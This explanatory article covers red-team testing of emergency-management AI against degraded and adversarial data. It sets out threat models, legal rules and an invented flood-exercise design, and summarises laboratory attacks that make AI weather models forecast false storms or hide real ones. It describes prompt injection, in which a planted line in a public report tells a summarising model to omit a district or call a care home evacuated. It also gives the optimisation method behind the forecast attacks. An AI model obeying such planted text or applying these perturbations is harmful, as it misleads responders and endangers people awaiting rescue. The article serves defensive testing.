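# Red-team testing of emergency-management AI against degraded and adversarial data

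## Emergency AI systems and the ways their data can fail

Red teaming tests a system by deliberately trying to make it fail, either by imitating an opponent or by recreating difficult conditions. Emergency services use artificial intelligence to forecast hazards, map damage, sort emergency calls and summarise reports. Each of these tasks depends on data that somebody else collected, often in a hurry and sometimes with equipment standing in the flood it measures. A red team corrupts the data on purpose and observes how the outputs change and how the people relying on them respond.

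*Degraded data* is missing, late, noisy, misaligned or out of date without anyone intending it. For example, a river gauge may stop transmitting because its mast has collapsed. *Adversarial data* is data that someone has altered or invented to make a system produce a wrong output. An intruder who controls the gauge's radio link, for instance, could send false reports of a normal water level. The two differ in their cause, which a remote operator may be unable to see.

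*Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a study by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the US Department of Homeland Security, urges AI developers to set up red-team programmes that attempt both to degrade data quality and to inject false data. No emergency agency appears to have published results from a standing programme of this kind. The evidence therefore comes from official guidance, laboratory experiments and the records of systems in use, and some of it comes from outside emergency management.

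### Where red teaming came from

The term "red team" comes from war games. Military staffs have long assigned some of their own officers to play the enemy, and American planners in the Cold War called that side red, after the Soviet Union. The red team attacked a plan as a capable opponent would, because the plan's writers were badly placed to see its gaps. The method spread to computer security in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force had specialists, then usually called tiger teams, break into the kinds of computers it meant to rely on. In 1974 two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, published an account of how they had bypassed the protections of Multics, an operating system with a high reputation for security.

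AI developers have since borrowed the term "red-teaming" for two kinds of test. One checks whether a system withstands bad data, and the other checks whether a chatbot will help a wrongdoer. In a test of the second kind in spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained feasible plans for attacks, according to its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model that refuses every dangerous request could still leave a flooded street off the map because a report arrived garbled. The subject here is the first kind of test.

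### How much AI emergency offices have

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the American market by the research organisation RAND, found 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support emergency work. Of these products, 53% serve disaster response, 36% serve recovery and 12% serve preparedness. About a quarter were built for emergency management, another quarter have some record of use in it, and nearly all the rest are general products that an emergency office might adapt.

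Emergency offices' use of AI lags well behind the supply of tools. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Argonne National Laboratory in which 11% of both local and state emergency offices had in-house AI capacity. In total, 58% of state offices and fewer than a quarter of local offices had access to some AI, either in house or through other bodies. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. Only 3% of state offices passed AI tools on to local or tribal offices.

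Those figures are more than a year old, and adoption may have risen since. They also understate exposure to AI, because an emergency manager can end up acting on the output of a partner's AI without having bought any. Utilities and public health agencies seem to be further along than emergency offices in adopting AI, mostly for administrative and communication work. Nearly three-quarters of the products have documented deployments at several sites or in several countries, but Jensen and colleagues did not observe how the products performed, and they warn against treating deployment as evidence of performance.

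### Four paths from source to decision

**Hazard forecasting.** Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October 2026. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that conventional models at first forecast a track further west, towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's AI model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The US National Hurricane Center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025. In September 2026, Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, ranked it the most accurate public guidance on storm tracks so far that year, ahead of the Center's own forecasts.

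A weather model of this type starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which weather agencies assemble from satellite, balloon, aircraft and buoy observations. The model projects this estimate forward in time, forecasters weigh the resulting storm track against others, and local officials decide whether to order an evacuation. Observations can be lost or corrupted at any point before they are assembled. For example, a satellite instrument can fail, or a buoy can break loose and report from the wrong place. An attacker could falsify data at a single station, although the agencies' quality checks and the weight of neighbouring observations would make this less effective. An attacker could also try to alter the assembled file, which every later step depends on. The model's excellent scores come from seasons when the supply of observations was largely intact, so they don't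 show how well it performs when that supply is disrupted.

**Damage mapping.** xView2, one of the tools in the RAND survey, aligns satellite images from before and after a disaster, finds the buildings and grades the damage to each one. The resulting map helps managers choose where to send search teams. Cloud or smoke can hide the ground, and the older image may predate a housing estate. If the two images are misaligned by a few metres, the software compares a roof with the garden next to it. Few people could tamper with a satellite, but the image files pass through ordinary computers, where they could be altered. Some damage tools also accept photographs from drones or phones, which are far easier to fake.

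Jensen and colleagues point out that the results damage-assessment tools produce during the response carry over into recovery. A house wrongly graded as sound on the first day may therefore still be recorded as sound when its owner asks for help.

**Call triage.** When a caller reports that a man has collapsed in a car park, the telephone network carries the voice and an approximate position. Software transcribes the speech, translates it if necessary, and suggests the type of emergency and its priority. A call-taker accepts or overrides the suggestion, and a dispatcher sends an ambulance. Some vendors of this software, including Carbyne, already have customers at many sites. Background noise can garble the transcript, a dropped line can cut it off, and the recorded position may be that of the nearest mast instead of the caller. A caller can also lie, which takes no technical skill. People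 have long made hoax calls that send armed police to an innocent household, and synthetic speech lets one person place many such calls at once.

**Summarising reports.** Officials coordinate the response to an emergency from an emergency operations centre. Staff there keep shared status boards on which field crews, shelters and utilities post what they know. Juvare's AI Assistant is one of several products that turn these posts into briefings using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The software selects relevant entries, the model condenses them, and a duty officer reads the result and allocates crews. Entries go out of date and contradict one another. Missing entries are the most misleading problem, because a shelter that has lost power posts nothing, and a fluent summary can make a district with no reports appear to be unaffected.

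Anyone who can post to the boards, or to a public feed that flows into them, can also post falsehoods. Language models are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone places text in material the model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a damage report from a member of the public might end with a line telling the model to leave the northern district out of its summary. The model may comply, even though a human clerk would find the line odd. Jensen and colleagues list prompt injection among the weaknesses specific to AI that traditional cybersecurity controls do not address.

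### Why a disaster makes the data worse

An AI model usually works best on data resembling its training data, but disasters damage the instruments that collect data. Barr and colleagues give examples from a city's water supply. Broken pipes make pressure and flow sensors erratic. An earthquake can move a sensor, which then sends misleading readings from its new position. Contamination produces water-quality readings unlike those of normal days. An earthquake can also eliminate an entire type of data by knocking out the traffic cameras, and a model that depends on them may only be able to raise an alert. These examples are illustrations, not measurements.

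Data may also arrive out of order. If a network fails for 24 hours while the sensors store their readings locally, the restored connection delivers a day of old data together with the new. Few models can use late data, and a poorly designed one could treat yesterday's water level as today's.

The products depend on the same fragile networks. Jensen and colleagues classified 78% as needing a continuous online connection, 11% as able to tolerate brief interruptions and 10% as able to work fully offline. Most cloud products also need the vendor's distant servers to stay up, so they can fail even when the local network works. About 44% of products require staff to keep supplying data, which is unlikely to get easier during a disaster, and 68% of the companies do not advertise round-the-clock technical help. The RAND team worked from public product information and inferred some of the connectivity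 requirements, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

Disasters also differ from the past events on which developers train their models. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by Europe's science academies, concludes that AI excels at standardised, data-heavy tasks, such as those presented by frequent floods and wildfires, but is not yet well suited to situations that are new or lack suitable training data. Even for a familiar hazard, a system that forecasts floods well on one river may fail on another where the hydrology, sensor coverage or historical record is different. Bad data is also hard to screen out, because a true reading from an unprecedented flood can look exactly like a false one from a broken gauge.

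Emergencies leave little time to work out which reports are true. Barr and colleagues observe that during a major incident, adversaries may inject false information while well-meaning citizens pass on unverified reports, in volumes that make manual checking impossible. Automatic checks must be fast, but they must not discard genuine reports that would change a decision. For some tasks, results are hard to check even afterwards. A storm's predicted track can be compared with its actual one, but SAPEA notes that questions about human behaviour or vulnerability depend on context and have no such clear benchmark.

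### What an attacker can reach, and to what end

Before testing, a red team has to choose a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For systems that look up documents before answering, Barr and colleagues note that an adversary's options vary with access to the model's parameters, the ability to send it queries and knowledge of the data. *White-box access* is full knowledge of a model's design and parameters. An insider at the vendor might have it, as might anyone studying a model whose parameters are public, but a hoax caller has only a telephone. An attack that succeeds only with white-box access reveals a real weakness, but it does not show that the hoax caller could exploit it.

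Where an attacker introduces false data matters as much as what the attacker knows. *Data poisoning* means corrupting the data used to train a model. Someone who mislabelled enough training images could train a damage-mapping model to classify roofs under blue tarpaulins as intact. The attacker would finish this work months before any hurricane, and the error would recur in every disaster until the developer found it and retrained the model. An attack on live inputs, such as a forged photograph or a false call, has to happen during the incident. It leaves the model unchanged and usually stops doing harm once operators identify and remove the false data, though crews may already have left by then.

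The boundary between poisoned training data and false live input is not always clear. Barr and colleagues count poisoning among the risks of a language model that retrieves documents to answer questions. If the model retrieves a forged document only when someone asks a question, the forgery is a live input under the definition above, no matter how long it has been in the document store. If a vendor keeps retraining a model on incoming data, a false report from one storm can become training data for the model used in the next storm.

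An attacker can use any of these means to fabricate an emergency or conceal one. A fabricated emergency sends crews where nobody needs them or causes a needless evacuation, and repeated false alarms teach the public to ignore warnings. However, operators can check the false report, and a second caller, a camera or a patrol car may show that there is no fire. Concealment leaves operators less to check because the attacker needs only an unremarkable reading or a gap in the data. Such gaps are common in a disaster, so operators can mistake a jammed sensor for one damaged by the storm. An attacker can also combine the two aims, since a false alarm on one side of a city can empty the fire stations on the other.

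## How official guidance and exercise practice shape a test programme

The European Union's AI Act will require some emergency AI systems to withstand both faults and attacks, and the US government's rules for its own agencies call for testing AI before use. Neither explicitly requires an emergency service to red-team its AI. Most practical detail on how to test comes from voluntary guidance and from the exercises that emergency agencies already run.

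### European law

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and places heavy duties on the providers of high-risk systems. One entry in its list of high-risk uses, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to prioritise those dispatches, or to triage emergency patients.

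The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the law but do not change it. The Commission describes their examples as non-exhaustive and open to revision.

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, an online list of examples, indicates which emergency software counts as high-risk. Software that ranks calls to 112, Europe's emergency number, by urgency is high-risk. So is an assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency, even though a human call-taker makes the decision. A wildfire model is high-risk if it gives clear recommendations on where to send crews, but a model that only forecasts floods or fires, with no link to dispatch, is not. Neither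 is software that transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out keywords. The Commission exempts a tool that combines readings from responders, drones and sensors for a commander on site, because it arranges existing facts without using them to rank casualties. A tool that summarises reports for an emergency operations centre might qualify for the same exemption.

These distinctions exempt much of the software that handles data between its source and a decision from the high-risk duties. A garbled transcript can lead a triage model to assign the wrong priority, yet a vendor selling the transcription tool separately would not have to meet the high-risk requirements for it. The exemption for the commander's tool rests on the assumption that the readings it arranges are correct. If a drone's position has drifted, the software evaluates nothing but still shows a casualty in the wrong place on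 the map, and rescuers go there.

Article 15 of the Act sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. Its fourth paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. Providers may meet this requirement with backups or fail-safe plans. It would plausibly cover a failed river gauge or a late data feed.

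The fifth paragraph covers adversarial data. It requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err. It is less clear how the paragraph applies to a hoax caller, who uses a telephone line open to anyone and has not broken into any system.

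Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no figures. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not specify that they must declare its accuracy when a feed fails. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards could supply the missing detail, and a provider that followed a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal would be presumed to comply. However, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, records that one standard, on quality management, was published that month and that the rest were still in development.

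The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A public dispatch centre that installs a triage tool in 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before Article 15 applies.

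### American federal rules

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It binds the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), but not the counties and cities that answer most 911 calls. Its strictest rules concern "high-impact" AI, which Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* lists human health and safety, and critical infrastructure or public safety, among the areas this category covers.

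Agencies using high-impact AI must test it before deployment, monitor it and keep it under human oversight. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* adds that agencies had 365 days to document compliance, which put the deadline in April 2026. Agencies must stop using AI that does not comply unless they grant a waiver.

The memorandum allows exceptions that could matter in a disaster. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that an agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. Small, short pilots may also be exempt. An agency rushing to deploy a damage-mapping tool after a hurricane might try to use either exception, although it would have to disclose a waiver publicly.

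Agencies also decide much of the detail themselves. The Federation of American Scientists said in 2026 that this flexibility makes consistent implementation harder. Two agencies could both report testing a tool before deployment, even if only one had switched off a data feed to see how the tool responded.

### Guidance on attacks and testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. It has no legal force. NIST separates predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots, and sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make its output wrong, extract private information or, with generative systems, get round the limits on what the system will produce.

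NIST's taxonomy can help a red team notice attacks it would otherwise miss. For a damage-mapping model, the team would consider altered images ("evasion" in NIST's terms) and poisoned training data. For a tool that summarises reports, it would add prompt injection through retrieved material, which NIST calls "indirect". An attacker could also reduce the tool's availability by submitting enough long reports to delay the briefing. The taxonomy covers only attacks, so the team needs another source for ordinary faults, such as a gauge that fails in a storm.

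In *AI Red Teaming*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Spring and Bawa argue that AI testing belongs within the ordinary testing, evaluation, verification and validation of software and should not be treated as a separate discipline. Verification checks whether software meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. They argue that features often thought peculiar to AI have long existed in other software. Their example of a safety risk is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with a software flaw that led to several deaths in 1986. They also point out that vehicle braking software has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians, and that changing a few bytes of a conventional program's input can give an attacker control of the machine.

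The Therac-25 flaw was a *race condition*, in which operations run in the wrong order, and such flaws are hard to reproduce. Late sensor readings in emergency data can cause similar trouble, so testers should replay the same readings in several orders.

The comparison is weaker for language models. A tester can check a braking program against its specification, but no specification determines which of 300 field reports belong in a one-page briefing, so emergency managers have to decide that before the test starts. Spring and Bawa accept that AI requires some changes to existing methods, but not enough to justify a drastically different approach.

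Their position is practical for a small emergency office, which can add corrupted data to the acceptance tests it already runs on new software instead of setting up a second process. When they wrote, CISA was helping federal and non-federal bodies with security tests and had begun to receive requests to test language models. Such tests mainly look for ways an attacker could get in, so the office would still have to test how the tool handles data feeds that are faulty but not under attack.

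### What emergency exercises already provide

American emergency agencies rehearse for disasters under a common method, FEMA's Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP). Planners begin with objectives, such as ordering an evacuation within a set time, and write a scenario that makes them hard to meet. They then write a *master scenario events list*, a timetable of scripted events called injects. For example, a controller might phone the duty officer at 02:40, posing as a police sergeant, and report water on the main road. The list entry for that call also states how the officer should respond.

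Controllers deliver these events and keep the exercise on course. Evaluators watch the participants and record what they do against guides written for each objective. Everyone discusses the exercise immediately afterwards, and the organisers later write an after-action report with an improvement plan that gives each corrective action an owner and a due date. Some HSEEP exercises are discussions around a table, while others have staff carry out their duties in real time.

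An AI red team can reuse most of this structure. The events list transfers particularly well because planners write down the right response in advance, which prevents testers from deciding afterwards that a poor output was good enough. The main change is that the red team puts events into the data feed, upstream of the model, whereas in an ordinary exercise a controller hands a message to a person. Evaluators then need to see the original data, the altered data, the model's output and what the duty officer did with it, so that they can determine whether the model missed a warning or the officer ignored one.

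Observers' notes are unlikely to capture all that. In exercises that Barr and colleagues ran in 2025, emergency managers complained that after-action reporting is slow and usually lacks information from the first 24 hours of an incident. An AI red team should have its software log every input and output from the start.

People in an exercise tend to blame odd data on whoever wrote the scenario. If the organisers warn them that some data will be false, they check more carefully than they would in normal work, and the results look too good. Mixing in sessions with clean data, without telling participants which sessions are clean, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

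### Programmes on the public record

In spring 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory held exercises in which emergency staff designed imaginary AI tools rather than testing real ones. Barr and colleagues ran them in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle with emergency managers and people from fire services, police, utilities, hospitals and the US Coast Guard. Participants identified their most pressing problems, then designed tools to solve them using cards that described what a technology could do, what it would look like and how a person would control it.

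The main activities were structured brainstorming, and none of them fed degraded or false data to a working system. They also focused on mitigation, the long-term work of reducing a hazard's effects, rather than disaster response. The 13 resulting technology profiles therefore provide no evidence of how any AI performs when its data is degraded or false.

The profiles are still useful to someone planning a red team, because the organisers asked participants to consider how each tool might go wrong or be misused. One group designed a dashboard to check the accuracy of incoming data, but worried that someone could manipulate its validation scores and that users would pass on its results without understanding how it had checked the data. A red team should therefore attack the checking software as well as the model it protects. Participants also said that staff hesitate to adopt a tool they use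 only during emergencies, which is a reason to test people on the screens they work with every day.

The International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation, has come closer to testing a working system. Its Signpost service gives information to displaced people, and its staff have red-teamed a chatbot built on a language model by asking it questions meant to draw out unsafe or invented answers. The work is relevant because a wrong answer about where to find shelter could do serious harm, but the testing appears to have focused more on users' questions and the chatbot's answers than on what happens when the information behind those answers is out of date or forged.

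No emergency agency has published its test results, so outsiders cannot compare how often different briefing tools detect that a gauge has stopped reporting, or learn how long duty officers take to reject a false report. Agencies may have run tests and kept the results private because a published weakness could help an attacker. They could still publish their test designs, the number of failures and whether a retest succeeded, without explaining how to carry out the attack.

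### Designing the tests

The sequence below combines the guidance with exercise practice; it does not come from any official standard. **The flood used to illustrate it is invented, including every time and measurement.**

A river is rising in a town at night. An AI summary tool reads river gauges, transcripts of emergency calls, drone images and public posts, and sends the duty officer a briefing every 15 minutes. The county's plan calls for evacuating a riverside care home in the northern district when the gauge at the town bridge reaches 3.8 metres. The river reaches that level at 02:40 and will overtop the flood wall at 04:30. Evacuation takes 90 minutes, so the officer must order it by 03:00.

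The team first decides which parts of the system to test. If it tested only the language model, it would miss a gauge reading that another program had already corrupted. Here the test covers everything from the sensors and telephones to the officer's order, including the transcription software, whatever its status under the AI Act. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators work out the context and goals with the people affected before testing. The care home's manager, for instance, would know whether 90 minutes is enough to move residents in the middle of the night.

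The county's threat model is an outsider who wants to delay the evacuation. This person can make phone calls, post publicly and send false readings over the gauge's poorly protected radio link. They also have a password for the server that stores drone images, but no access to the model's parameters. The team also lists faults that could occur without an attacker, based on maintenance records and the memories of staff who worked through previous floods.

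The red team needs a hydrologist who can judge whether a false gauge reading is plausible, a call-taker who knows how frightened callers sound, a security tester, and someone who understands the data feeds. The vendor's engineers can provide access and explain the product, but they should not grade the results. Spring and Bawa go further and define AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party.

The team tests a separate copy of the system that cannot send messages to crews or the public. Since most emergency AI products run on a vendor's servers, the county may have to negotiate for this copy in its contract. Exercise organizers usually mark every message as an exercise to prevent a false alarm, but a label inside the data could change how a language model responds. The team can instead put the label on the screen around the briefing, so that people see it but it stays out of the model's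 input.

In the baseline run, the team replays the flood with intact data. The officer reads in the 02:45 briefing that the river has passed 3.8 metres and orders the evacuation at 02:50, with ten minutes to spare. Without this run, the team could blame bad data for a later failure that also occurs with good data. The baseline also shows how often the tool flags genuine reports as suspect.

**Degraded and adversarial runs.** The team then introduces faults, first accidental and then deliberate. It starts by changing one feed at a time so it can trace each failure to a cause.

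| Feed | Fault in the degraded run | Fault in the adversarial run | Expected safe behaviour | Measure recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River gauges | The bridge gauge stops at 02:15, when it reads 3.7 metres | False readings show the river falling at the bridge while the upstream gauge still rises | Give the time of the last trusted reading, point out the rise or conflict upstream and ask for a check on site | Minutes from 02:40 to the evacuation order |
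| Call transcripts | Line noise turns "Mill Lane" into "Hill Lane" | A synthetic voice reports people trapped on the far side of town | Mark the doubtful street name, link to the recording and attribute the report to one unconfirmed caller | Calls placed in the wrong street, and crews sent there |
| Drone images | Pictures taken at 00:30 arrive at 02:30 | An intruder replaces a picture of the northern district with one from a dry day | Show when each picture was taken and set aside any that conflict with the flight log | Statements in the briefing that rest on an old or forged picture |
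| Public posts | A phone mast fails and the northern district goes quiet | A post contains an instruction to list the care home as already evacuated | Report that no posts have arrived from the north, and list the home as evacuated only once staff or a crew confirm it | Share of runs in which the briefing omits the district or repeats the false claim |

The silent gauge shows why the team has to define safe behaviour carefully. If the tool keeps showing 3.7 metres as the current level, every figure on the screen is a genuine measurement, but the most important one is out of date. The river never appears to reach 3.8 metres, so no briefing calls for an evacuation.

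A language model can give different outputs from the same data, so the team repeats each run. Even 20 runs without a failure leave considerable doubt, because a tool that fails in 14% of runs would have about a 5% chance of passing all 20.

The combined run tests a sensor failure and a false report together, because an attack can happen during a storm. The bridge gauge fails at 02:15, and at 02:35 an account posing as the river authority posts that the level is 3.3 metres and falling. The post would be easy to reject if the gauge were working, but now it gives the only current figure for the bridge. The tool should still not treat that figure as a measurement.

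Four feeds that can each be clean, degraded or falsified produce 81 possible arrangements, and repeating each 20 times would take 1,620 runs. Software can replay that many unattended, but a duty officer might manage only a few a day. The team can therefore search for the worst arrangements automatically and test only those with the officer. If it has to limit the number of runs, it can begin with the 12 arrangements in which one feed is degraded, an attacker has falsified another, and the other two are clean.

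The team grades the severity of each failure by its effect on the decision. A failure that changes nothing, such as a misspelt street name, is minor. A failure is moderate if the officer loses time but still gives the evacuation order by 03:00, and serious if the order comes later than that. It is critical if the order never comes, for example because the officer believes the home is already empty. Automated runs have no officer, so the team grades them by the time of the first briefing that gives adequate grounds to evacuate. The team records separately how much access the attacker needed, because a combined score could hide a critical failure that anyone with a telephone could cause.

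**Stopping rule.** Before the baseline run, the organisers write down what would halt the exercise, such as a real emergency or a test message reaching a live system. They also decide which results would keep the tool out of service. In this example, one critical failure that an outsider could cause with a phone call or a public post is enough. If there is no such failure, testing ends when the team has completed its planned list. The team doesn't stop early because it has gone an afternoon without finding a failure, since it may only have run out of ideas.

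Each failure goes into the improvement plan with an owner and a due date, and the team retests the tool after each fix. Suppose the vendor changes the tool to mark any gauge reading older than ten minutes as out of date. The team repeats the original fault, then tries variations, such as a gauge that keeps transmitting the same old number with a new timestamp. It also repeats the baseline, because a tool that flags every reading would pass the fault test but be useless to the officer.

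The team should retest whenever the vendor updates the model, even if the county has changed nothing. Under the amended AI Act, a significant design change can bring an older high-risk system under the full rules once they apply. After a successful retest, the county can run the tool alongside its normal procedures for a season without relying on it. Schwartz and colleagues similarly describe red teaming as a way to identify failures and field testing as a way to determine their extent in regular use.

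## Laboratory attacks on AI weather forecasts

The flood exercise used a handful of faults that people had thought of in advance. A global weather model takes in millions of numbers, far too many for a red team to corrupt by hand, so researchers use a computer to search for the changes that most damage the forecast. Since 2025 several groups have done this to published AI models, making false storms appear in forecasts and real ones disappear.

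All of this work used archived weather data. In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) wrote that they knew of no such attack on a working forecast system.

### From observations to a forecast

Weather instruments measure the atmosphere at scattered places and times, but most AI weather models need values at every point of a regular grid. A one-degree grid has 65,160 points, and one snapshot of the world's weather on it holds more than five million values for temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at many heights.

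*Data assimilation* turns the scattered observations into this grid. A weather centre starts from a short forecast that it made a few hours earlier, called the background, and adjusts it to fit the new observations. Both contain errors, so the centre gives more weight to whichever it expects to be more accurate. For a single temperature x, with a background value b and an observation y, it looks for the x that minimises

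(x − b)² / σ_b² + (x − y)² / σ_o²

where σ_b and σ_o are the typical errors of the background and the observation. Suppose the background is 20 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer with a typical error of 2 °C reads 23 °C. The best estimate is 20.6 °C. If an intruder had added those three degrees to the thermometer's reading, the grid would have moved by only a fifth of the lie. A real system solves for all the values together, so each observation also shifts the estimates around it.

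*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) reports that satellites supply nearly 90% of the data used in weather forecasting. One satellite in polar orbit scans the whole Earth about every 12 hours. Whoever controls it can therefore influence almost every grid point, but only slightly, because other instruments measure the same places.

The AI model then predicts how the grid will change. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, takes two successive weather grids and produces the one for 12 hours later. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in stages until a plausible grid remains. The new grid then becomes the latest input for the next round, so a two-day forecast takes four rounds. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, so forecasters run the model several times to see how much the results vary. An error in a starting grid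 carries into every later round and can grow.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Suppose an attacker wants the forecast to show a hurricane over a city that will not have one. Let x be the genuine grid, f the forecasting model and δ the *perturbation*, the change that the attacker adds to the grid. The attacker chooses a function A that measures how far a forecast is from the desired one, then looks for the δ that minimises

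A(f(x + δ)), while the size of δ stays below a limit ε.

Running the search with different limits finds the smallest change that reaches the target. The function A can express almost any aim. To fabricate a gale over London, for example, Imgrund and colleagues suggest setting A to the negative of the lowest wind speed forecast anywhere in the area, so that minimising A raises the wind throughout the area.

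This search is practical with AI models because a computer can work out, for each of the millions of inputs, whether raising or lowering it would bring the forecast closer to the target. Developers use much the same calculation in training, when they adjust the model's parameters to fit past weather. An attacker uses it to alter the weather data fed into the model, without changing the parameters.

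Mahendran and colleagues consider the equivalent attack on a physics-based model infeasible because it would cost too much and take too long. They may underestimate a state attacker, since some weather centres already calculate similar sensitivities for simplified versions of their physics models during data assimilation.

The search also has legitimate uses. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) presents a method that leaves an AI model fixed and adjusts the grid from six hours earlier until the resulting forecast fits real observations. An attacker would do much the same but fit the forecast to a false outcome, so tools that meteorologists build to improve forecasts could also help someone falsify them.

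### False extremes in GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and paired each with a random time in 2022. They altered the grid two days before that time and tried to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain at the chosen place. They took the median effect over five runs.

To define "extreme", the researchers found each year's largest departure from the seasonal norm at each grid point, took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, and averaged it over the globe. This threshold is roughly a once-in-a-century departure for an average place. They then measured how much extra noise the attack had to add to the grid to push the forecast past the threshold.

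| Forecast variable | Increase in noise needed to reach the extreme threshold | Average effect at the maximum increase of 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s more, averaged over 12 hours |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C more |
| Rain | Under 0.05% | 221 mm more in 12 hours |

The added wind alone, 111 km/h, is close to the 119 km/h at which a tropical storm becomes a hurricane. The added heat would raise a 15 °C afternoon to almost 40 °C. A forecaster would doubt effects that large, which might defeat the attacker's purpose. An attacker who stopped near the threshold would need less noise and produce a more believable forecast.

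Places further from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but on average still less than the maximum. The choice of attack method mattered much more. Because GenCast removes noise repeatedly, the exact calculation takes too much computing, so the team devised an approximation. They also tried two existing methods, which other researchers had designed for image generators and robot controllers. Neither reached the threshold for wind or rain within the limit, and only one reached it for temperature. A red team that had tried only those methods might have wrongly concluded that GenCast's wind and rain forecasts were safe.

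### What the noise limit measures

In the experiments by Imgrund and colleagues, the attack could alter values across the whole grid. The team limited how much noise it added to each variable, not how many values it changed. They write in the abstract that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, which a reader could mistake to mean that the other 99.9% stay the same.

The percentages in the table measure the growth in total noise, not the size of the alteration. When errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations (a measure of typical size) add together. If natural error has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker's alteration has one of 0.07, the total is √(1 + 0.07²), or about 1.0025. On this reading, a 0.25% increase in noise means the alteration is about 7% as large as the natural error, and the 0.08% needed for extreme wind means it is about 4% as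 large. This is consistent with *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, in which Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) followed the original code and reran the attack with a limit of 0.07.

These alterations are still small, and a statistical test run under ideal conditions caught few of them. However, the limit applies to the spread of the alterations over the whole globe, so they can be larger in some places if they are smaller elsewhere. A single grid point near the target could therefore change by more than 7% of its natural error.

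The comparison with one satellite is an estimate. About 100 weather satellites feed ECMWF's system, so the average satellite accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. Imgrund and colleagues set their limit at 0.25% to be cautious. They did not simulate how false readings from a particular satellite would pass through data assimilation.

### Hiding real disasters

The team also tried to conceal three historical disasters, using the maximum noise and altering the grid two and a half days before each one peaked.

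Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain and flooding to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast correctly forecast that the storm would strengthen and bring intense rain when it was given the genuine grid, but it forecast no rain in the target area when it was given the altered one. The maps for the intervening days show the storm dropping its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reaches land, which a forecaster could easily accept.

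In an attack on a forecast of the 2006 European heat wave, Imgrund and colleagues targeted only the eastern part of the hot area, but the extreme heat also disappeared from the forecast for neighbouring areas. The attack produced temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which any forecaster would question during a heat wave. They suggest that an attacker could avoid such suspiciously low values by aiming for a specific temperature instead of the lowest one possible.

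Researchers used Hurricane Katrina, which struck in 2005, to test whether they could move a storm in an AI forecast. They searched for a change to the input data that would reduce the wind at the predicted landfall near New Orleans and increase it at another point on the coast. The forecast track shifted to the new point. Although they had targeted only wind, the low pressure at the storm's centre moved too, so the false storm's wind and pressure were at least consistent with each other.

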